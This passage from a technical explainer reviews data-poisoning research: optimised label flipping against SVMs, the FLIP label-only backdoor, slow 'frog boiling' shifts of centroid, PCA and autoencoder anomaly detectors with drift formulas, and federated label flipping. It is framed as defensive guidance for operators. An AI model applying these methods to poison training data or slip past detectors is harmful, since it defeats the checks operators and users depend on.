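| Straight boundary, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight boundary, RBF SVM | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Curved boundary, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Curved boundary, RBF SVM | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

In tests on ten real datasets, with 200 training examples, the optimised attack had to flip between 17% and 44% of the labels to bring a linear SVM to 50% error, which is no better than tossing a coin. For an RBF SVM, it had to flip between 2% and 22%. The 2% figure deserves some suspicion because it comes from a dataset called covtype, where the plotted error rates start at 35% or more, so the classifier was probably poor before the attack.

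Xiao and colleagues conclude that their method needs fewer flips than the simple rules. Their figures clearly support this for the RBF kernel, where their method needed fewer flips on all ten datasets at this training size. For the linear kernel, flipping the furthest examples first needed fewer flips than their method on four of the ten. This is convenient for an operator, because the simple rule takes only one trained model and a sorted list. A provider that flips the labels on the spam its filter classifies most confidently may produce most of the worst-case damage, at least if its filter is close to linear.

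Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) used a more direct search in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*. Their program tries flipping each training label in turn, retrains the model, and measures the loss on validation data. It keeps the flip that raises the loss most, then repeats the process to choose the next one. They attacked a linear classifier on three datasets, with 100 training examples and ten random splits for each. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and 4.5 on Spambase.

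Even six times the original error may be modest, because a linear classifier separates the digits 1 and 7 very well. The budget was also large, and Paudice and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the training data, the features and the learning method. They call this unrealistic but defend it as a worst case, which Cinà and colleagues also recommend using to test defences. However, according to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2017 that optimised flips also work against linear models whose internals the attacker can't see.

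An operator can't run the search by Paudice and colleagues at full scale. Choosing 20 of 100 labels to flip requires training 1,810 models, which is quick when the models are tiny. The mail provider would need 100,000 retrainings to choose a single flip. It can run the search on a small sample, or search over slices instead of single messages.

An attacker who can change inputs as well as labels does more damage, but perhaps not much more. Müller and colleagues compared their random mislabelling with an attack that starts from wrong labels and then adjusts the inputs step by step to raise the loss. At the same 10% budget, mean accuracy was 90% with random mislabelling and 88% with the combined attack. On Spambase, the figures were 82% and 79%. In these small datasets, the wrong labels alone accounted for most of the drop in accuracy.

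### Backdoors from labels alone

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that an attacker can create a backdoor by changing only training labels. People had long assumed that the inputs must be altered too, because the model has to see the trigger during training to learn to respond to it. In their attack, FLIP, the attacker changes some labels on ordinary images, and none of the training images contains the trigger. The trained model classifies normal images almost as well as before, but when the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a truck, the model classifies it as a deer.

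FLIP chooses the labels in three stages. The attacker first trains his own models on images that contain the trigger and records how their parameters change. He then searches for labels for the clean images that would push a model's parameters in nearly the same direction at each step. These labels are "soft", meaning that each one is divided between several classes. Finally, he ranks the images by how strongly their soft labels favour a wrong class over the right one, and labels the top images with that wrong class. He discards his models and gives the victim only the labels.

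Jha and colleagues tested FLIP mainly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They used several neural networks, including ResNet-32 and VGG, and several triggers. The sinusoidal trigger is a faint wave pattern over the whole image, and the pixel trigger changes three pixels. "Success" in the table is the share of triggered images that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

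| Labels flipped | Accuracy on clean images (ResNet-32, sinusoidal) | Success (ResNet-32, sinusoidal) | Success (VGG, sinusoidal) | Success (ResNet-32, pixel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 (0.3%) | 92.3% | 12.4% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 92.1% | 54.9% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| 500 (1%) | 91.7% | 87.2% | 21.4% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7% | 99.4% | 48.0% | 21.2% |
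| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9% | 99.8% | 69.5% | 29.9% |

Simpler ways of choosing which labels to flip, such as relabelling random trucks as deer, needed about ten times as many flips to install the backdoor. The results also depended on the trigger and the model (last two columns). On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with more varied images, the success rate was 56% at 500 flips and only 57% at 1,500.

The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which model the victim will train. With 1,500 flips, labels that Jha and colleagues designed for ResNet-32 still gave 98% success on the related ResNet-18. Success fell to 40% when the victim retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained network of a different kind. The attack depended more on knowing the training images and weakened as the attacker knew fewer of them.

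Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the main result as part of a study of how to find such labels before training. They trained ResNet-32 three times on the truck-to-deer labels that came with FLIP, again with 1,500 flips. Average success was 99.7%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. Both results are close to the published ones. This run confirms the effect of the published labels but doesn't test whether someone else can produce them. Their other runs do, using new labels they made with the FLIP pipeline for three more pairs of classes, and success was between 94% and 99%. One of these figures needs a small correction, because a model trained on clean labels already mistakes about 6% of triggered dogs for cats.

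For another trigger, made of small black-and-white patches, Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9% success, but Dey and Islam got 32.4%. The published trigger had a patch in each of the four corners, while Dey and Islam put a patch in only one, and they ran the test once. They don't treat it as a fair comparison, and it would be wrong to call it a failed replication. The lower figure may mean that it is hard to teach a model a very small trigger through labels alone. The weak results for the three-pixel trigger also suggest this.

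The most useful detail for an operator may be that 1,297 of the 1,500 labels flipped in the reproduction belonged to trucks, although FLIP doesn't force the flips into one class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 trucks, so an attack that changed 3% of all labels changed 26% of the truck labels. If the whole loss of clean accuracy had fallen on trucks, accuracy on trucks would have dropped by about 31 points. Dey and Islam measured only overall accuracy, so the real drop may have been much smaller, but an operator who tracks accuracy by class is more likely to notice the damage than one who tracks only the total.

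Both studies used only images, so it is unclear how much of this applies to mail. The attack would flip 2,000 to 3,000 labels in a training set of 100,000, which is within the spammer's 6,000 clicks. But FLIP picks the best labels to flip from the entire training set, while the spammer can label only the mail that reaches his accounts. The attack would be much better suited to someone who could edit stored labels.

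A company that supplies labels from its own model would fit it too. Training a new model on another model's outputs is called distillation, and researchers had considered it safe. Jha and colleagues explain that a new model trained on clean images labeled by an ordinary backdoored model responded to the trigger only 0.2% of the time. They then built a version of FLIP that supplies soft labels, and it did pass the backdoor to the new model. The mail provider gets 2,000 labels a week from an outside language model. If it stores only "spam" or "legitimate" for each message, without the model's scores, a dishonest vendor can put less information into each label and would have to corrupt nearly all 2,000 to reach even 2% of the training set.

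### When models resist

A model resists flipped labels best when it has plenty of correctly labelled examples close to the mislabelled ones. Xiao and colleagues' experiments show this for RBF SVMs, which rely on nearby examples. With 100 training examples from a9a, one of their ten datasets, the optimised attack had to flip 7.7% of the labels to reach 50% error. It had to flip 12.0% with 200 examples and 14.1% with 300. For linear SVMs, the necessary share stayed about the same, so the number of flips grew roughly in proportion to the data.

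If that proportion held for 100,000 messages, an attacker would need at least 17,000 flips to make a linear filter no better than guessing, nearly three times what the spammer can supply. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from only 300 examples, and a filter becomes useless to its users long before it reaches 50% error. Still, attacking a single slice takes only 201 flips, so the provider should expect attacks on slices first.

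Mislabelled borderline examples also do little damage. When Xiao and colleagues flipped the labels of the examples nearest a linear SVM's decision boundary first, they had to flip more than half of all labels to reach 50% error on every dataset with 200 training examples, and more than 80% on one of them. Honest labellers mostly disagree about borderline mail, so a provider that has had 3% honest mistakes for years shouldn't conclude that its filter can tolerate 3% malicious ones. Xiao and colleagues similarly think that learning methods designed to withstand random label noise may assume too weak an attacker.

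### Testing a filter before an attacker does

The provider can measure much of this damage by flipping labels itself and retraining copies of its filter on them. In *Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks*, Butt, Hussien and colleagues (2023) trained each of four standard intrusion-detection models once on clean labels, once with 20% of labels flipped at random, and once with flips chosen by distance. They consider the distance-based flips more realistic because those flips target the most influential examples.

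For the mail provider, flipping a random 20% would mean 20,000 labels, more than three times what the spammer can supply, so the flip budgets should come from the audit instead. The test also needs runs that concentrate the flips on one slice. A reasonable set for one slice of 400 messages would be no flips, 600 random flips across all spam, 600 flips on the spam that the filter classifies with the most confidence, and then 50, 100, 200 and 300 flips inside the slice. For each run, the provider measures false positives and recall on the trusted set, both overall and on the slice.

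Each run should be repeated several times with different random starts, because training results vary. In the three runs by Dey and Islam on identical flipped labels, clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.35 points. In the 400-message example, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.4 points, so if that model varied as much, a single pair of runs couldn't distinguish the attack from chance. The effect on the slice is far larger, but measuring it requires enough test messages from the slice in the trusted set. Fifty are enough to detect a collapse from 96% to 0%, since each one changes recall by two points, but a result from five would mean little.

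These tests show what particular flips do, and a cleverer attacker may find more damaging ones. Only a certificate can rule out greater damage for every possible choice of flips within a budget. But even a rough test estimates how many flips it takes before the filter delivers a given kind of spam, and the provider can compare that number with its audit. For the 500 messages that imitate a bank, the majority count gives 251 flips. Suppose retraining shows that it takes 320, because other phishing mail with correct labels helps the filter. If the provider samples one clicked message in ten, the spammer's clicks put about 600 labels in the training set, so he can still succeed if most of them are on the bank messages. Halving the limit to 10 clicks per account would leave him with about 300 labels, which is too few unless he buys more accounts.

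## Calculating how far small steps can move a model

The estimates so far cover a single retraining round. For one simple kind of detector, formulas show how far frog boiling can move the model over many rounds. They also show when it is a serious danger and when it adds almost nothing to an ordinary one-round attack.

### A test that moves with the model

The mail provider's limit of two percentage points was measured from a baseline that moved every week, because each new model became the next baseline. An acceptance test that compares new data with the current model also has a baseline that moves each time the model is retrained.

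The clearest example is a centroid detector. It turns each input, such as a web request, into a list of numbers and treats the list as a point in space. It averages *n* past points to find their centre and accepts any new point within distance *r* of that centre. It raises an alarm for any point further away and keeps that point out of training. The method is crude but fast, and security researchers have often used it to detect intrusions.

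Suppose an attacker wants to send a harmful input that lies 4*r* from the centre. If he sends it now, the detector raises an alarm. So he first sends points on the line between the centre and his target, each just inside the boundary. Each accepted point pulls the centre a little towards the target. Once the centre has moved by 3*r*, the target lies on the boundary and the detector accepts it.

This attack wouldn't work if the detector compared every new point with its original centre. Every accepted point would lie within *r* of that centre, so their average would too, however many points the attacker sent. But the detector would also start to reject honest data as that data drifted, which is why operators let the centre move.

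Nelson and Joseph analysed this attack in 2006 for a detector that keeps all its past data. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) extended the analysis to detectors that discard old data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) gives the fullest version and also covers false alarms. The proofs assume that the attacker knows the centre exactly and that *r* is fixed. If the detector also recalculated *r* from recent data, the attacker could try to widen the boundary as well as move it.

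### What the training window changes

If the operator keeps all past data, each new point counts for less than the one before. The first attack point joins *n* others and moves the centre by *r*/(*n* + 1), the next moves it by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* attack points:

shift = *r* × (1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)) ≤ *r* ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

The two sides are almost equal when *n* is large. Solving for *i* shows that the attacker needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points to move the centre by *D* radii. With *n* = 1,000, a shift of 3*r* takes about 19,000 points. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance, the reassuring result that Nelson and Joseph had reached.

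But if a detector never discards old points, neither an attacker nor honest changes in the data can move it much. Most operators use a limited training window, so each new point has to replace something. In the simplest version, called "average-out", the new point replaces an imaginary point at the current centre. Each boundary point then moves the centre by *r*/*n*, no matter how many came before, so *i* points move it by *ir*/*n*. A shift of 3*r* now takes only 3,000 points.

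Kloft and Laskov prove this formula for average-out. It also holds on average if the detector discards a random old point each time, because the average position of a random point is the centre.

Most real pipelines discard the oldest data, and Kloft and Laskov offer only a short argument that the result for this rule is similar. The shift still grows in proportion to the number of points, but the attack is faster than under average-out. The oldest points come from before the attack and lie around the original centre, so discarding them removes data that kept the centre near its starting position. Each attack point moves the centre by *r*/*n* plus a share of the distance between the current centre and the discarded point. These steps add up to a shift of 3*r* after about 1,670 points, and in the long run the centre moves about twice as fast as under average-out.

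| Shift of the centre | Keep everything | Replace an average or random point | Replace the oldest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1,720 points | 1,000 | 690 |
| 2*r* | 6,390 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| 3*r* | 19,090 | 3,000 | 1,670 |
| 4*r* | 53,600 | 4,000 | 2,170 |

Discarding whichever old point is nearest to the new one keeps the window varied, but it offers little protection when inputs have many dimensions, as real ones usually do. Kloft and Laskov could not find a formula for this rule, so they simulated it with 100 starting points, 500 attack points and between 2 and 100 dimensions. The shift again grew linearly. With few dimensions, the attack made about as little progress as it does against a detector that keeps every point, but with many, it moved the centre even faster than under average-out.

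To turn these counts into weeks, suppose the mail provider keeps a separate centroid detector for each business that sends newsletters through it, based on that business's last 1,000 messages. A fraudster opens an account, sends 1,000 ordinary newsletters and then sends 250 messages a week to move the centre. If the provider updates the detector after every message, he moves the centre by 3*r* in about seven weeks. If it retrains once a week, he needs eight weeks, because all of one week's messages have to pass the same test. If it kept every message, he would need about a year and a half.

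A larger window slows the attack in proportion. With 2,000 messages in the window, the attacker would need about twice as long, but the detector would also take twice as long to adapt when an honest business redesigns its newsletter.

### When honest data pulls the model back

The fraudster gets this far because he supplies all the data for his own detector. When a detector pools data from many people, honest points keep arriving and pull the centre back. Let *v* be the attacker's share of new points, and suppose for now that the detector accepts every honest point.

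When the centre has moved by a distance *s*, an attack point pushes it forward by *r*/*n*. Honest points still average out at the original centre, so each one pulls it back by *s*/*n* on average. The centre stops moving when the push and the pull balance:

*vr* = (1 − *v*)*s*, which gives *s* = *vr*/(1 − *v*)

With a 5% share, the limit is 0.053*r*. However long the attack continues, the centre will not, on average, move any further. This guarantee is much stronger than the one for a detector that keeps everything, because a patient attacker can eventually move that detector's centre as far as he likes.

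The size of the window doesn't appear in the limit. It affects only how quickly the centre gets there. Kloft and Laskov show that after *i* points, now counting honest ones too, the average shift under average-out is

*s* = (1 − (1 − (1 − *v*)/*n*)^*i*) × *vr*/(1 − *v*)

With *v* = 5% and *n* = 1,000, the centre moves on average 61% of the way to the limit within 1,000 points and 94% within 3,000. The actual shift varies by chance, but the variation shrinks as the window grows. In a simulation with a window of 100,000 points and an attacker who supplied 5% of the data, the measured shift followed the formula closely.

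The limit also shows how much the attacker gains because the detector's centre moves. If the detector compared new points with a fixed centre, his points could lie at most *r* from it, and the average of all the data would move by at most *vr*.

| Attacker's share | Limit with a fixed test | Limit with a moving test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05*r* | 0.053*r* |
| 20% | 0.20*r* | 0.25*r* |
| 50% | 0.50*r* | 1.00*r* |
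| 80% | 0.80*r* | 4.00*r* |
| 100% | 1.00*r* | None |

If each retraining round uses entirely new data, an attacker who supplies 5% of it moves the centre by 0.05*r* in the first round and by only another 0.003*r* in all later rounds combined. An attacker who supplies 80% moves it by 0.8*r* in the first round and can eventually move it by a total of 4*r*. The moving test is therefore most dangerous where one party supplies most of the data. The operator should calculate *v* separately for each slice of the data that has its own model or acceptance test.

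An operator can also use the formula to calculate the share an attacker needs to get a known bad input accepted. If the input lies *D* radii beyond the boundary, the attacker needs a share of at least *D*/(1 + *D*). For the target at 4*r*, where *D* is 3, that is 75%.

The limit holds only if the average of the honest data stays the same. If honest data drifts towards the attacker's target, the centre moves with it and the attacker only has to cover the remaining distance. He could wait for such a drift.

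### How the limit fails when honest points are rejected

The other assumption, that the detector accepts all honest points, is harder to defend. As the boundary moves towards the attacker's target, honest points on the opposite side fall outside it, so the detector rejects them and they never enter training. These points would have pulled the centre back the most. Without them, the attacker's share of the accepted data rises, and the remaining honest data lies closer to his target.

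An extreme example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that half of the honest points lie 0.98*r* from the centre in the direction of the attack and half lie 0.98*r* away in the opposite direction, and that the window is large. An attacker with a 5% share should move the centre by at most 0.053*r*. But once it has moved by 0.02*r*, all the points on the far side are more than *r* away and the detector rejects them. The honest points on the near side now pull the centre forward. It comes to rest where

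0.05*r* = 0.475(*s* − 0.98*r*)

which gives a shift of about 1.09*r*, twenty times the supposed limit. The honest data did most of the work.

The operator would see this happening, because the detector would be raising an alarm on half of all honest traffic. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule: if the share of honest points that the detector rejects rises above a cap α, the operator treats this as an attack and restores the original centre. They also assume that honest data is symmetrical along the direction of the attack. The average shift then stays below

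(*v* + α(1 − *v*))*r* / ((1 − *v*)(1 − α))

With *v* = 5%, this limit is 0.058*r* for a cap of 0.5%, 0.063*r* for 1%, 0.17*r* for 10% and 1.11*r* for 50%. With no cap, α can approach 100% and the limit disappears. An operator who relies on the attacker's small share must therefore also monitor false alarms and cap them strictly.

Estimating the false-alarm rate is difficult if nobody checks the alarms. The detector can't distinguish a rejected honest point from a rejected attack, so the operator needs a sample of traffic known to be honest. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, for instance for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate, and only then training the detector on it.

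### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the formulas on ten days of requests to a web server at a Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin. They drew 2,950 of the roughly 145,000 requests at random to serve as normal data. The attacks were 69 examples of 20 real exploits, which are inputs that make vulnerable software run an attacker's code. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained and set *r* so that about 0.1% of normal requests fell outside it.

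In one experiment the attacker supplied all the new data, and the detector kept a window of 250 requests, discarding the nearest old point each time. The attacker succeeded with every exploit after adding requests equal to between 2% and 35% of the window. The attack progressed at about half the speed given by the average-out formula, partly because real requests can only approximate the ideal attack points. An attacker has to piece attack requests together from normal ones, and the results can be conspicuously long.

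These attacks succeeded quickly because the exploits lay close to normal traffic. In a further experiment with 1,000 training requests, the 20 exploits were 0.058*r* to 0.179*r* beyond the boundary. By the formula, an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit, to get one accepted. With 10%, he would succeed with five of them.

Kloft and Laskov then simulated attacks with the nearest and furthest exploits. They mixed attack points with normal requests, and the detector could reject either kind.

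| Exploit | Distance beyond boundary | Share needed, by formula | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin (nearest) | 0.058*r* | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV (furthest) | 0.179*r* | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The formula was accurate in both cases, even though the detector could reject honest requests. They also measured how often it rejected them during attacks and concluded that a cap of 0.5% would be practical for this server. The data came from one small web server, and the normal requests did not drift during the simulations, so the results are a good test of the mathematics but weaker evidence about a busy site whose traffic changes.

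Kloft and Laskov consider it hard for an attacker to obtain a share of 5% or more of the traffic on a highly visible site. That may be true for the site as a whole, but if the operator trains a separate detector for each page, an attacker could easily reach that share on a page that few people visit.

### A traffic detector that learns patterns

Other detectors have no single centre to move. The backbone-network detector that Rubinstein and colleagues attacked in 2008 uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. For traffic on many links, each direction is a pattern, such as a group of links whose traffic rises and falls together. The detector treats the four strongest patterns as normal, subtracts whatever they explain from each new measurement, and raises an alarm if too much is left over.

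To fool the detector, the attacker has to add traffic that varies a lot along the path he wants to flood later. Steady extra traffic would not work, because PCA picks out variation. If the added traffic varies enough, one of the four patterns turns towards that path. The detector then treats big swings there as normal, so little is left over when he floods the path.

Rubinstein and colleagues used measurements from Abilene, a research network in the US with 12 connection points. The data covered 54 links, each measured every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. Trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of the simulated floods. When the attacker spent one week adding an average of 4% more traffic to the links on his path, the detector missed about 8% the following week. When he added 10%, it missed 24%. The attacker did best by adding most of the extra traffic when traffic was already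 high.

A slower attack was more successful. When traffic volume grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading the detector. If that growth compounds, the volume ends up about 16% above normal, so the result can't be compared directly with the 10% added in a single week, and some of the gain comes from adding more junk. Going slowly helps because each week's traffic looks much like the previous week's, which the detector has already learned. Using more than four patterns did not help. The same group later built a more robust detector called ANTIDOTE.

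### Network coordinates

The Minnesota attack on network coordinates targeted online estimation rather than classifier training. Each computer continually adjusts its own position, without labels or retraining rounds. But the acceptance test has the same flaw, and Chan-Tin and colleagues measured what an attacker could do with it on a real network.

The system ran on about 400 machines in PlanetLab, a worldwide set of research computers. Each machine used a statistical filter to discard updates that differed too much from those it had recently accepted. The attackers joined after two hours, when positions had settled, and reported false positions that moved towards a distant target in small steps. The measure of accuracy was relative error, which is the gap between the estimated and actual delay divided by the actual delay.

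Without an attack, the median relative error was below 0.15. With attackers on 5% of the machines, it was 0.28 after two hours and 0.57 after 14, so a typical estimate was wrong by more than half. The two-hour figure is hard to reconcile with their median error of only 0.25 after more than six hours of an attack from 11% of the machines. The 14-hour figure fits better with the rest of the data, since they also found errors above 0.5 at a similar time in a run with 5% attackers.

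For comparison, Chan-Tin and colleagues ran an older attack, which reports random positions, on a network without the filter. The error reached about 0.23 with 11% attackers and then stopped rising. The slow attack eventually did more damage than this, even though the network it targeted had the filter.

They also varied the size of the steps, measured in milliseconds of estimated delay, with 11% attackers:

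| Step size | Effect on the median error |
|---|---|
| 2 ms | No change for four hours, then a rise |
| 5 or 10 ms | A rise after two hours; about 0.6 after 16 hours with 10 ms |
| 50 or 100 ms | About 0.4 after 16 hours |
| 250 ms | The attack failed |

The most damaging step size was well below the largest one that had any effect. An operator who tests a pipeline with only one step size could therefore badly underestimate the damage. Operators should test several sizes, starting far below the rejection limit.

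One of two other defences that failed set aside 8% of the machines as trusted. These communicated only with each other and calculated the settings for a filter that the rest then used. In simulations, attackers on 20% of the machines split the network into two groups, until a machine was on average 2.2 times as far from the centre of the other group as from the centre of its own. Although the filter's settings came from trusted machines, each ordinary machine still judged new updates partly by its own past errors, which the attackers had influenced, so they could still shift which updates it accepted.

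The median error hardly changed throughout this attack, even as the network split in two, so an operator watching only that figure would have seen nothing wrong.

The other defence, Veracity, had seven witnesses check each reported position and accepted it if at least four found the error small enough. On PlanetLab, attackers on 15% of the machines raised the same ratio to 3 without failing any check, because the witnesses judged each error separately and nobody added the errors up.

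### Classifiers retrained over many rounds

Of these experiments, the one in *BEBP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) is closest to an ordinary retraining pipeline. It uses a method called chronic poisoning to attack intrusion detectors that learn from traffic labelled normal or abnormal. The attacker can't change existing data or labels, but knows the training data, can see how the current model classifies an input, and can add new examples before each retraining.

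The attacker starts from normal examples at the edge of the normal data and moves them outwards in steps, checking how the model classifies them each time. When the model classifies them as abnormal, he steps back and continues with smaller steps, which brings him very close to the decision boundary on the normal side. The model is then retrained with these examples labelled as normal. Its boundary moves towards the abnormal data, and the attacker repeats the process from there.

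Li and colleagues ran 15 rounds against six standard classifiers on three public datasets, repeating each experiment ten times. The table gives accuracy on held-out data from KDDCUP99, one of the three datasets, for which they used 6,472 training examples. The four SVMs differ in the shapes their decision boundaries can take.

| Model | Before | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
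| Naive Bayes | 92.6% | 61.0% | 42.9% | 36.8% |
| Logistic regression | 97.9% | 93.1% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Linear SVM | 98.1% | 93.0% | 87.8% | 72.8% |
| RBF SVM | 98.1% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 74.6% |
| Sigmoid SVM | 96.4% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 70.1% |
| Polynomial SVM | 92.9% | 85.2% | 78.6% | 39.9% |

About 29% of the held-out examples were normal, so a model that called everything normal would score 29%. Naive Bayes, which treats each feature separately, ended not far above that. Logistic regression's score fell least here, but on Kyoto 2006+, a dataset of network traffic at Kyoto University, it fell from 98.3% to 54.2%, so logistic regression isn't reliably safer.

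Li and colleagues set the attacker's budget at 7%, but they seem to apply it in every round, adding new attack examples each time without removing any or bringing in new honest data. If the attacker used the full budget, his examples would make up between about 35% and 64% of the training set after 15 rounds, depending on whether the 7% refers to the normal examples or to all of them. Judging by the formulas for centroid detectors, this matters because nothing pulls the boundary back without new honest data. The attack is therefore more like the fraudster's attack on his own newsletter detector than a spammer's attack on a shared filter.

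The experiment therefore shows that small steps can ruin several kinds of classifier when nothing counteracts them, but 7% of the data may not be enough in a pipeline where the other 93% is new and honest in each round. An operator can test this by repeating the experiment with a realistic supply of fresh data and the pipeline's actual training window.

The attack also relies on self-training, since an example near the boundary enters the training data as normal only because the current model classifies it as normal. If staff labelled the examples, correctly labelled examples would strengthen the boundary instead of moving it.

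### Damage that waits for the last batch

In all these attacks the model gets steadily worse on at least some inputs, so an operator who measured its performance on those inputs could notice. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that hides the damage until a final training step. It applies to models that learn continuously, updating their parameters after each small batch of data.

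The attack exploits the way such a model learns. In each step, training moves the parameters against the gradient, the direction that would increase the loss fastest. If β is the size of the step, *g*ᵇ the gradient on the new batch and *g*ᵗ the gradient on the test data, one step changes the loss on the test data by approximately

−β (*g*ᵗ · *g*ᵇ)

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so the product in brackets is positive and the loss falls. The attacker slightly alters a long series of batches so that the model continues to perform well but the two gradients come to point in opposing directions for one chosen batch. When the model trains on that batch, which can consist entirely of clean data, the product is negative and the step damages the model instead of improving it.

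Pang and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 clean steps and then 1,000 altered steps. Its accuracy stayed at 82.1%. One more step, on a clean batch, reduced it to 27.7%. Without the altered steps, a single poisoned batch reduced accuracy only from 83.4% to 72.1%.

That result comes from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker alters the gradients. When the attacker could alter only the images, the final step lowered accuracy by about 3 to 11 percentage points. The drop reached 12 points when the experimenters also changed a training setting, which someone who only supplies data couldn't normally do. Poisoned batches without preparation lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points, so the preparation still clearly helped. In most of these runs, the attacker altered every image in the preparation phase. When the attacker altered only a tenth of them, the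 final step lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

He also had to know the model's current parameters throughout, which few outsiders would. The mail provider has two further protections. It tests each new filter after training, so a sudden fall in accuracy would stop the deployment. It also trains a new filter from scratch every week, which wouldn't inherit the parameters the attacker had prepared. A service that updates a live model with every batch has neither protection, and checking accuracy before each update wouldn't help, because accuracy is normal until the last update.

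### Why industrial detectors are harder to move

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) studies detectors for industrial plants that are based on autoencoders, neural networks that compress sensor readings and then try to reconstruct them. An autoencoder trained on normal readings reconstructs new normal ones well, so a large error suggests an attack. To avoid false alarms, the detector reacts only if the error stays above a threshold for several readings in a row.

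The attacker controls some of the sensors and wants the detector to accept a particular false signal later, such as a low water level in a tank that is full. He sends readings that gradually approach that signal, and the operator retrains the detector on any readings that raised no alarm. Kravchik and colleagues developed two ways to calculate the attacker's readings. One moves step by step from normal signals towards the false signal, and the other uses gradients to find the readings that bring the detector closest to accepting it.

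They report that both methods worked on artificial signals and on data from real test plants, but that a plant under active control was harder to attack. They studied this case in a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. The difficulty seems to come largely from the plant, so the result doesn't show that autoencoders are resistant to frog boiling.

In a plant, the controller reads the same false signals as the detector and responds to them. If a sensor reports a slightly low water level, the controller pumps in more water, which changes other readings. The combination may look abnormal even though each false reading was small. The controller's response can also undo part of the poisoning. By contrast, someone who sends extra requests to a web server doesn't change what other visitors send.

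The attacker in the plant also has a narrower aim than Li and colleagues' attacker, who succeeds if the detector gets worse in almost any way. The plant attacker needs the detector to accept one specific sequence of readings while still treating normal operation as normal, because a rise in false alarms would draw attention. False alarms on honest data similarly limit how far an attacker can move the centre of a centroid detector, but only if somebody acts on them.

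## Handling clients that send model updates instead of data

In federated learning, the operator can no longer inspect the training labels. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own private data and sends the server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, called an update. The server averages these updates into a new shared model. According to the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), this rules out many familiar defences because they depend on inspecting the training data directly.

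Suppose the mail provider sells its filter to hospitals and law firms that won't let mail leave their own servers. Each client trains the filter on its own mail and its staff's spam reports. The provider's server weights each client's update by the number of messages the client trained on, averages the updates and sends out the new filter. One retraining round now contains hundreds of these averaging rounds. To attack the filter, a dishonest client only has to relabel some spam as legitimate and then run the provider's software as usual.

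### How a flipped label reaches the shared model

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, trace the effect of one label. For each class, the model outputs a probability *p*. Let *y* be 1 for the class named by the label and 0 for the others. With the usual training loss, the gradient at each output is

error = *p* − *y*

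Suppose the filter gives a message a 0.9 probability of being spam. If the label is "spam", the error at the spam output is −0.1, and training raises that output slightly. If the client has flipped the label, the error is 0.9, and training lowers the output nine times as strongly. The weights for features present in the message, such as the sender's name, change most.

If ten clients with equal weight each hold a copy of this message and one flips its label, the nine honest errors add up to −0.9 and cancel the attacker's 0.9, so the filter stays at 0.9. In general, if clients with a share *v* of the weight flip the label, the probability settles near 1 − *v*, which matches the earlier formula for flips in one direction. As before, *v* depends on the slice. For example, if only two of 1,000 firms hear from a certain sender and one of them is dishonest, *v* is 50% for that sender's messages.

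An experiment in *Federated Art Chase* (2026) roughly supports this. One malicious client had 9.8% of the total weight but only 31 of the 1,381 training pictures of circles. After it relabelled them as donuts, the model mistook 0.6% of test circles for donuts. When three malicious clients had 34.3% of the weight and 64.3% of the training circles, the model mistook 12.6% of test circles for donuts. A simple majority count would have predicted nearly 100%.

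### Early measurements

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues ran an early series of tests on image classifiers in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020). They divided the training data at random among 50 clients and trained for 200 averaging rounds, drawing five clients for each. Malicious clients relabelled every picture of one class as another. The table gives the loss of recall on the relabelled class, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. The dog and airplane classes come from CIFAR-10, and the coat class from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey clothing pictures.

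| Malicious clients | Dog to cat | Airplane to bird | Coat to shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 10.2 | 16.0 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 14.1 | 29.2 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 48.3 | 28.7 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 73.0 | 37.1 |

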